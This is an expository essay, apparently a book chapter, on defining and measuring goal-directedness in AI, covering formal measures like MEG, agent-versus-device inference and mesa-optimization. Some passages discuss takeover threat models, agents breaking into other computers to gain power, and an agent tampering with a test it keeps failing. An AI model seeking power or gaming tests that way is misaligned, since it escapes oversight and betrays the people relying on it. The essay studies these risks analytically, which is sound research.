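Ngo counted a GPS navigator as consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion. It compares many routes, but all its plans are lists of roads. A simple navigator doesn't account for the traffic jam that its own advice may cause on a side street. A route from Lisbon to Warsaw covers a great distance, but the navigator optimizes for little except driving time. It is fully coherent, because nothing in it competes with finding the best route.

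GPT-3 could describe a language model when prompted, and a few examples could switch it from translation to arithmetic. Nobody had shown that it chose words by comparing their consequences. Its score for coherence depends on what one attributes the goal to, and the bicycle buyer in a single conversation would score higher than the weights.

A coding agent asked to repair a program reads the files, writes a plan, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls this last behavior goal persistence and treats it as separate from independent operation, which means making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking the user. An agent that never asked a question but gave up at the first error would have plenty of independence and little persistence. The agent in the table loses a point for coherence because during a long job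 it may forget a requirement from the original request.

Its 3 for planning also rests on the assumption that the agent's plans drive its behavior. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes being able to plan from being driven by planning. An agent might write a sensible plan and then do what it would have done anyway. One way to check is to change the plan partway through and see whether the agent's behavior changes too.

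Dung has a rule for saying that one system has more agency than another. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of systems A and B on dimension i, then A has more agency than B when

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

This rule puts the coding agent above GPT-3 in the table. It doesn't rank the navigator against either of them, because the navigator is more coherent than the coding agent, and the navigator and GPT-3 are each ahead on some traits. Adding up the scores would put the navigator above GPT-3, by 7 to 4. But if self-awareness and flexibility counted three times as much as the other traits, GPT-3 would be ahead by 10 to 9. So the question of which system is more goal-directed may have no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

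### How much is enough

One purpose of such comparisons is to decide whether a system could be dangerous, but a profile of scores isn't enough to decide that. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagined a series of systems that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A later system also controls the windows, and one far along the series will upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace suspected that the series involved several different axes. She pointed out that arguments for catastrophe depend on systems being some distance along the series, and that nobody had established how far.

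She also described a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. Assuming it wants the house tidy would predict its behavior well in ordinary houses. But no part of the machine searches for new ways to tidy a house, so one should not expect it to find any in an unfamiliar situation. So the fact that a goal predicts a system's behavior well in familiar conditions is poor evidence that the system would go to extremes to achieve it.

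David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, defined the threshold by how far an agent would go to gain power. Power may help with many goals, and many agents may pursue some of it, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI could score high on all six of Ngo's traits and still have several goals that limit how far it would pursue any one of them.

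Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would pursue power to that degree. In support, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognize what was wrong with the idea, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over hours of work with real tools.

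Carlsmith breaks the threshold into separate conditions. Two of them require an agent to have "adequate" coherence, enough to carry out the plan it has chosen, and an "adequate" time horizon, long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. The necessary horizon gets shorter as agents get faster at acquiring and using power. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he finds it much less clear that seeking power would be their best option, all things considered.

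A scale therefore makes the yes-or-no question more specific. Instead of asking whether a system has goals, we ask whether it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain from taking over other computers. How far ahead is enough can depend on the danger. A two-hour horizon might be long enough for an agent to tamper with a test it keeps failing, but far too short for a scheme to take control of a company. A total score is little help, because skill at planning can't make up for a horizon that is too short.

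Some researchers want a yes-or-no answer about whether a system has mechanisms that store and stabilize goals or only appears to have goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* places everything from simple physical systems to language models on a continuum, but it also proposes tests for this distinction. A high score for how well goals fit a system's behaviour would not give these researchers the answer they want.

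A threshold can be useful even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. Suppose that engineers turn the thermostat into the builder of the mining empire through thousands of tiny upgrades. No single upgrade makes a harmless device dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat was dangerous all along or that the empire builder is harmless. The same reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a person bald. Differences too small to matter individually can matter a great deal when they add up. Clear cases also remain clear despite the vague boundary, just as noon is clearly day even though no one can name the minute when dusk turns into night. Dung asks only that an account of agency give a definite answer for most kinds of systems, and expects some borderline cases.

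Vagueness is also different from ignorance. People can settle a borderline case by agreeing on a definition, as the law does when it sets adulthood at 18, but a definition won't help them find out whether a coding agent with a week to finish its task would break into other computers. Grace's threshold is uncertain largely because nobody has measured how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster, and a coding agent could be well past it without anyone knowing.

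## Measuring how well a goal explains behavior

Claiming that a goal predicts a system's behavior better than other descriptions do requires a way to measure how well each one predicts it. A goal can be written as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Measuring how close the system comes to maximizing that function is useless on its own, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function perfectly.

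### Every behavior maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering an argument based on theorems about rational choice. According to these theorems, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is following a strategy that some other strategy beats. People could not spot such mistakes in an AI much smarter than they are, so to them it would look like an expected utility maximizer. Many people thought such maximizers were dangerous.

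Shah imagined knowing a system's entire policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history of observations and actions. One can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A function can award one point at each step for doing whatever the system did, so that the system scores 1 at every step and any other behavior scores less. For the bicycle buyer, this function awards a point for offering $220 at the moment when the model offers $220. If the model had paid the full $400 at once, another function of the same form would have fitted just as well. Nobody can use such a function to predict the next offer, because writing the function requires already knowing that offer. Explaining the behavior of Dennett's lectern by a desire to stay where it is has the same defect.

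The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepted the construction but proposed a way to separate useful utility functions from empty ones. On this proposal, a system's behavior is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating the system as a maximizer of expected utility. The post discusses Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the robot's behavior. So would a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that leads to whatever twitching leads to, but it would be much longer and predict nothing more.

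The post also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as goal-directed is their best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many of his relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing goals, and asked whether they should worry that the laptops will take over the world. His objection counts against the looser version but not the first, because a technician has a better model of the laptop. Another reader raised a practical difficulty with both versions, which is that finding out whether a planned AI is best described as a maximizer would require working out how it would behave, and by then people could check directly whether it would deceive anybody.

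### Agents and devices

A year and a half before that exchange, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. An observer starts out thinking the two equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule to the observed behavior:

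P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability that agent descriptions give to the behavior, averaged over many possible goals. M_device is the corresponding average over many possible input-output rules. For each goal, the calculation finds the best actions for reaching it and assumes that the agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. It then averages over values of ε from 0 to 1, so a system that often makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

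They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each device description specified a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules of this type.

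The table lists a score for each path under the two kinds of description. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the path, so lower is better. Training a language model reduces this same quantity.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
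| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing target midway, agent limited to one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing target midway, agent allowed to switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of about 7 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still scored higher because that balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. On the path where the triangle changes target, it looks like an agent only if the observer allows agents to change goals occasionally. Otherwise, it looks like a device.

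These results depend on which descriptions Orseau and colleagues included. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the test didn't compare it with the device rule, even though they remarked that one may be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls. For the random path, treating all four moves as equally likely would score 100 × log 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because it divides all the probability between two families of descriptions even when both fit poorly.

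The result also depends on how descriptions are weighted. Orseau and colleagues suggested giving a device description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that shorter ones count for more. But a device description can itself contain a planning program and a goal, so an agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of the planning program. Penalizing computing time as well as length weakens this effect, but almost everything may then start to look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions isn't counted. To compensate, they suggested penalizing goals twice as heavily per bit. They acknowledged that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

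### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) defined an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition. "It wants to stop the water" fits the rock's effect perfectly, but the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They argued that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They also thought the method would fail for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, since the choice is already too short to compress.

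Their own example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that had been going right in order to get the cheese will start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it did not choose.

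The mouse must have a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter secretly moves it just once, the mouse's failure to adapt is no evidence of what it wants. The reason the mouse adapts also matters. If its choice had no effect on where it ended up, a mouse that cares only about the cheese would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location. If it still responded, something other than wanting the cheese would have to explain its behavior.

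Whether a system passes this test depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep working as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues classify the process of training a system by reward as an agent but say that the trained policy generally is not, since it does not change once training ends. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

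In the forum discussion *discovering agents*, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. A co-author replied that both inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right. People would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

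The test also requires distinguishing single events, such as one trip to the cheese, from the lasting rules that govern them. When trials repeat, the rules are whatever stays the same from one trial to the next. But Roman Leventov, a participant in the same discussion, pointed out that a person can adopt a new policy because of a single event, and that other people take this into account when dealing with that person. The co-author granted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and thought the definition was valuable mainly because one could run the experiment in principle.

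### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a number. They noticed that the test of Kenton and colleagues could give different answers for essentially the same mouse, depending on whether the researcher had marked any variables as lasting rules. Their own measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system that makes one decision among n possible actions, the formula is

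MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ log π′(d | s) − log (1/n) ],

where the maximum is over the model policies π′ described below. The parts are:

- π is the system's actual policy, the probability with which it takes each action d in each situation s.
- U is the utility function that the researcher suspects the system of pursuing.
- π′ is a model of an agent that pursues U with some degree of skill. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, the researcher takes the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, which keeps the model from assuming anything else about the agent.
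- log π′(d | s) scores the model's prediction. It is 0 when the model was certain of the action taken, and more negative the less likely the model thought it.
- log (1/n) is the score of someone who treats all n actions as equally likely, so subtracting it leaves the improvement over blind guessing.
- E_π averages over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the level of skill that predicts it best.

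For a single decision, the model policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). When β is 0, the model agent chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the better action more reliably, and when β is negative, it tends to choose the worse one.

Consider a mouse that faces two exits and can tell which one has cheese behind it. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The model predicts it best when it also gives that exit a probability of 0.8, so

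e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits, the model's average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72. Guessing between two exits scores −1. The difference is about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues used natural logarithms, which make the same quantity 0.19.)

| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG in bits |
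|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 1 | ∞ | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because never getting the cheese would be just as unlikely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention, but do not use, a variant that distinguishes the two by giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

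The score measures how much evidence the behavior provides that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. At 0.28 bits per trial, ten trials yield an average of 2.8 bits, or odds of about 7 to 1. Larger tasks allow higher scores. A chess program that chooses among 30 legal moves 40 times could in principle reach 196 bits. The mouse's score of 1 therefore doesn't mean it cares less about cheese than the program cares about winning.

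MEG avoids the trivial utility function by restricting what U can depend on. The researcher defines U over the cheese or some other part of the world, not over the mouse's own movements. If U could depend directly on the movements, every policy without randomness would get the maximum score. The score is zero when U depends only on things the system cannot affect, and doubling every utility does not change it.

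When the researcher does not know the system's goal, a second version of the measure searches over many utility functions and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in Cliff World, a grid of 40 squares where an agent must get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 (in natural logarithms) on the true utility function. With four goal squares, the best policy scored only 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than its real goal did.

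Mistakes lowered the scores sharply. When the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 on the true utility function but still scored 26.1 on a fitted one. One likely reason is that the model agents in MEG seldom make serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to err at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. It was still heading for its goal most of the time, so the 2.4 reflects the assumed pattern of mistakes as much as the agent's aims.

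MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow's outcome as for a goal about next week's. An experiment can therefore detect such an agent without lasting a week. However, a high score for a near goal doesn't show whether the agent wants that outcome for its own sake.

### One policy, many goals

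Because systems make mistakes, different goals can explain the same behavior, depending on how well one assumes the system pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the agent's biases. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They proved that any reward function can be paired with a planner to fit any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

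The bicycle buyer's replies, for instance, fit all of these pairs:

- It wants a low price and bargains sensibly.
- It wants a high price and always does what serves that aim worst.
- It wants nothing and has a fixed habit of replying this way.
- It wants to produce exactly these replies, and does so.

The last pair uses the same construction as Shah's utility function. Watching the buyer in more situations would not rule out the strange pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the complete policy. They argued that choosing the simplest pair would not rule them out either, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The last two pairs add almost nothing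 to that description. The first normally takes more information, because it also has to separate what the buyer wants from the mistakes it makes. The second pair is about as long as the first, because it is the first with the sign of the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back.

The result about simplicity is less rigorous than the first one, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann had to assume a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined exactly. Still, their argument shows a limit of compression. "It wants to win" can greatly shorten the description of a chess program's moves, but so can "it has a habit of moving as if it wanted to win".

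All four descriptions of the buyer predict the same replies in every situation, so an interpretationist can reply that there may be no further fact about which one is correct. But the choice matters to anyone who plans to change the system. If engineers corrected the buyer's reasoning, a buyer that wanted a low price would bargain even better, whereas one that wanted a high price and had been reasoning backward would pay the full $400. The choice also matters when a machine is meant to serve a person by inferring what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work which shows that, whatever such a machine does, some possible reward function makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst case.

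Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring goals from behavior requires assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Measures of goal-directedness make such assumptions too. Orseau and colleagues assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, while MacDermott and colleagues assume that worse mistakes are rarer. MEG gives equal scores to seeking and avoiding cheese, which reflects part of the problem, because it cannot distinguish a competent mouse that wants cheese from a mouse that doesn't want cheese but acts against its own preferences.

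### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

In 2025, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard tested MEG on harder cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In the first, the grid has no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting it, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MEG gives both a score of 0, the highest possible in that grid. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move also gets 0. In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard thought the result here depends on how one models the mouse's choices and what counts as affecting the outcome.

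MacDermott and colleagues said that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that scores 0 in an empty grid may therefore still want cheese, and putting some in the grid would test this. The stone is harder to test because it won't move however the grid is arranged, but a goal that never affects behavior has no predictive value.

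Finer distinctions between goals are harder to test. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese and eat later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one can distinguish a goal described by some list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition added. An experimenter can replace the cheddar with cream cheese, or offer cheese that the mouse can only eat tomorrow. Each such experiment eliminates some candidates, but no finite series of experiments eliminates all of them. That is often acceptable, since someone who wants to keep mice out of a pantry doesn't need to know whether they are after the protein. For an AI system it can be dangerous, because two goals that predict the same behavior in every test so far may lead to very different behavior once the system has new powers.

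The last case involves two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and choose their moves. If they compete, the best move for one depends on how the other decides. Even a mouse that moves second has to work out whether its rival turned away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may be reasoning about the other's reasoning. Game theory has methods for solving such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the methods require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate and what they know.

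Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, partly from these cases, that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They can still accept the measures as tools when researchers state the assumptions and use them in suitable settings. Their examples support the claim that a score depends on the chosen outcomes, goals and environment. But a quantity can be relative and still be measured objectively, as a train's speed is measured relative to the track. The comparison is imperfect because physics has an exact rule for converting speeds between frames of reference, while nobody has a rule for converting a score for "wants cheese" into a score for "wants protein".

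### What a language model would require

A language model directly outputs only text, and MacDermott and colleagues warned that measuring its goal-directedness toward that text would not be very insightful. With a flexible enough utility function, one could say that the model wants to write whatever it writes. So a researcher studying the bicycle buyer should choose a target other than the buyer's words, such as the final price. It would also help to group the countless possible replies into a few decisions, such as holding firm, raising the offer, accepting or walking away, although this loses information. If the buyer holds firm but does so politely to please the user, for example, the researcher would record only that it held firm.

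To compare agents with devices, the researcher would need a list of candidate goals and a way to compute the best reply for each. The choice of device descriptions matters just as much. If they use only the seller's last few words, almost any competent buyer will look like an agent. The network itself is also a device description, and it gives the exact probability of every reply, so a goal can score better only if the researcher penalizes the network for the length of its billions of weights. A fairer comparison might use a much smaller model trained on written scenes of haggling. If "it wants a low price" predicted the buyer's replies to strange sales tactics better than this small model did, that would be evidence for the goal.

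The causal test could be applied to language models even though their weights, like those of any trained policy, stay fixed during a conversation. Kenton and colleagues noted that it is easy to tell a person in ordinary language that the consequences of an action have changed, and one can tell a language model the same way. The system under test would then be the weights together with the conversation. For example, the prompt might state that the seller adds $5 to the price every time the buyer asks a question. A buyer that wants a low price should stop asking questions. In a control conversation, questions would not affect the price, so the buyer should have no reason to avoid them. An arbitrary rule like this is better than a familiar one because few written scenes of haggling contain it. Leventov's objection has some force here, since the sentence about the seller is both an event in the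 conversation and a change to the rules that govern the rest of it.

Applying MEG would require many repetitions, because the researcher has to run alternative conversations with the same seller to find out what would have happened if the buyer had replied differently. If the seller is a person or another language model that adapts to the buyer, this becomes the problem of the two mice. Using a seller that follows a fixed script avoids the problem, but the score then applies only to sellers of that type. Even with the same seller, two nearly identical buyers can get very different scores if one makes an unusual opening offer and so spends the rest of the conversation in a different situation.

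MEG also compares the goal with random behavior, which is a very weak baseline for a language model. Suppose the buyer has two options at each turn, and "it wants a low price" gives the option it takes a probability of 0.8. That is an improvement of log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits over guessing. But if "it is following the usual scene" also gives that option a probability of 0.8, the goal predicts the choice no better than the relevant alternative does. To use MEG in the dispute about text predictors, one would have to replace the random baseline with the best available description that mentions no goals.

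Finally, each method needs an assumption about how the model makes mistakes, and there is little reason to expect it to make them as a person or a mouse would. One option is to measure the model's skill separately, by telling it to get the lowest price it can and recording how well it does. Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, estimating what a model can do before judging how fully it uses those capabilities. If the model bargains well when told to but not otherwise, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

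## The view that goals are internal structures

On the internal-structure view, a system has a goal only if it has a particular kind of internal state or process, however it behaves. People who hold this view can accept that behavior is evidence about goals, but they deny that behaving as if one had a goal is enough to have one. For example, telling a language model to get the lowest price it can will show how well it bargains, but not what goes on inside it.

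### Why behavior may not be enough

When Ngo published his six traits of goal-directedness in 2020, he also explained why Dennett's account didn't satisfy him. The intentional stance works well on people and familiar machines because we already have a good idea of what their goals are likely to be. Someone who sees a stranger running toward a bus knows the stranger is trying to catch it, because people often do that. We don't have this background knowledge about a network with a trillion weights. We could use human goals as a guide, but how well they predict an AI's goals is one of the questions a theory of agency should answer.

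Ngo's other objection concerns systems that try and fail. A beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. To recognize that goal from the bad moves, an observer has to know something about how the beginner thinks, for example that he never looks more than one move ahead. Ngo concluded that finding the goals of such systems requires examining the structure of their thinking. The numerical measures of goal-directedness allow for mistakes, but each relies on an assumed pattern of mistakes. Someone who could follow the computation would not need that assumption. They might even be able to tell a buyer that wants a low price from one that wants a high price and always reasons backward, although the two would write the same replies.

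Ngo used the Go program AlphaGo as an example in an exchange with a researcher who wanted to define goal-directedness by behavior alone. AlphaGo searches through many ways the game might continue and selects moves that do well in a lot of them. One of its parts, the value network, estimates how good a position is. The value network can also choose moves without the search, and it still plays very well. Ngo thought it would be difficult to tell the full program from the value network just by watching them play. But knowing which one is playing is very useful for predicting moves in positions nobody has seen them face. For example, a group of stones might be safe only if a chain of thirty forced moves ends well. The full program can follow the chain, while the value network has to judge the position without looking ahead and may get it wrong if nothing similar came up in training.

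The other researcher understood Ngo to mean that behavior is what matters, but that it is very hard to extract the relevant information from it without assumptions about how the system thinks. An interpretationist can agree with that. The full program and the value network behave differently in some positions, so the example doesn't settle whether two systems could behave alike in every position and still have different goals.

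### Searching for an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, which the system represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the cap's designer, who did the searching.

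Training is an optimizer too, because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. Like the bottle cap, most image classifiers were optimized but don't optimize anything themselves. But training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and call the objective it uses its mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective happened to lead to good performance in training, so it may differ from the one they intended.

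Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions. Arguably even a brick has the behavioral objective of doing whatever it does, but that is as uninformative as Shah's utility function. A mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should be more meaningful, because the network computes its actions from the mesa-objective. For the same reason, they expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing the mesa-objective in unfamiliar surroundings.

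In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave the same way during training. In a new maze with a blue door and some other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will go to a red object instead of the door. If researchers could read the objective inside the agent, they would know which kind they had before they tried the new maze. Knowing this in advance would matter for a system that could do serious harm the first time it met a new situation.

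The definition has problems, some of which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged. They assumed that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but added in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Ngo thought the definition was a promising start but objected to the phrase "explicitly represented", asking what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objected that the definition puts gradient descent in the same class as a human planner. Gradient descent does search for a low loss, but only by finding one small improvement to a network's weights at a time.

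Research on mice gives some support to Ngo's doubt about explicit representation. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard infer that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found activity in mouse brains that tracks the animal's progress through a task. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a search for a stored description of the goal could fail even in an animal that everyone regards as goal-directed.

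### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block made a stronger claim about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them is intelligent.

His example is a machine that takes its replies from a table. From all the typed conversations that could take place in an hour, programmers store every one in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the reply that comes next. It would pass any hour-long test, although all it does is match strings of text. Any intelligence its replies show belongs to the programmers who chose them.

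The same method could produce a machine that bargains for a bicycle. If the programmers kept only conversations in which the buyer bargains well for a low price, the machine would respond to the other customer, the $15 lock and the story about unpaid rent exactly as a determined buyer would. Assuming that it wants a low price would predict its replies as well as the same assumption predicts a person's, even when the seller used new tactics. Many people would still doubt that the machine wants anything.

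Dennett answered that such a table would be too large to exist. If a conversation lasts 1,000 words and ten different words would be sensible at each point, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system must produce its replies without storing them all, which is why Dennett expected a finite brain to need representations of some sort. In practice, if a goal attribution succeeds across a very wide range of situations, the system almost certainly has a rich internal organization.

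This is a good defense of the intentional stance as a way to find out about real systems. It is a weaker defense of interpretationism, because interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have a goal, and a counterexample to such a claim doesn't have to be buildable. An interpretationist could accept that the table has goals, or attribute them to its programmers, as one might attribute a puppet's goals to the Martians who control it remotely. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

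Block thought that intelligent systems could work differently from people. He imagined Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make movies that we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He called it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, a language model could be intelligent even if it works very differently from a brain, but Block's argument leaves open which internal workings would make it intelligent.

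### What researchers have found inside language models

GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not store a table anywhere near the size of Block's, so a language model must produce most of its replies in some other way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examined whether models have inner representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, both of which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires. They found strong evidence of representations but left the question about dispositions open.

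Much of the evidence for representations comes from probes. A probe is a small separate network that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes its input. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of these moves, the model did just as well on those games, so it had not simply memorized games.

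Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that models' outputs depend on their inner states, and that some of these states mirror the structure of what they represent, as with colors and directions. But an accurate representation of a board is not a goal, since someone can know where every piece is without caring who wins. These probes don't indicate whether the model prefers one position to another.

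The evidence about action is more mixed. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a way to divide some money, and if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder, while a version based on GPT-4 did not change its offers. But the GPT-4 version tended to ask for less as the responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that models can reason about other players. They find the behavior of coding agents more striking because these agents carry out much longer plans.

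They also give reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and each session usually begins without memories of earlier ones. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a request changes what a model does, it is hard to see its actions as different means to one end. One reply is that each session involves a different agent with its own goals. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein think researchers need to measure how stable models' strategies are when the prompt changes.

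They expect the question to be easier for people who look for internal representations than for interpretationists, because behavioral evidence about models is limited and "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". But anyone with the weights can record every activation in the bicycle buyer and still not know which of them, if any, amount to wanting a low price. Behavioral evidence is also less scarce than they suggest, since researchers can restart a model from the same point thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person.

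### Classifiers for goal-directedness

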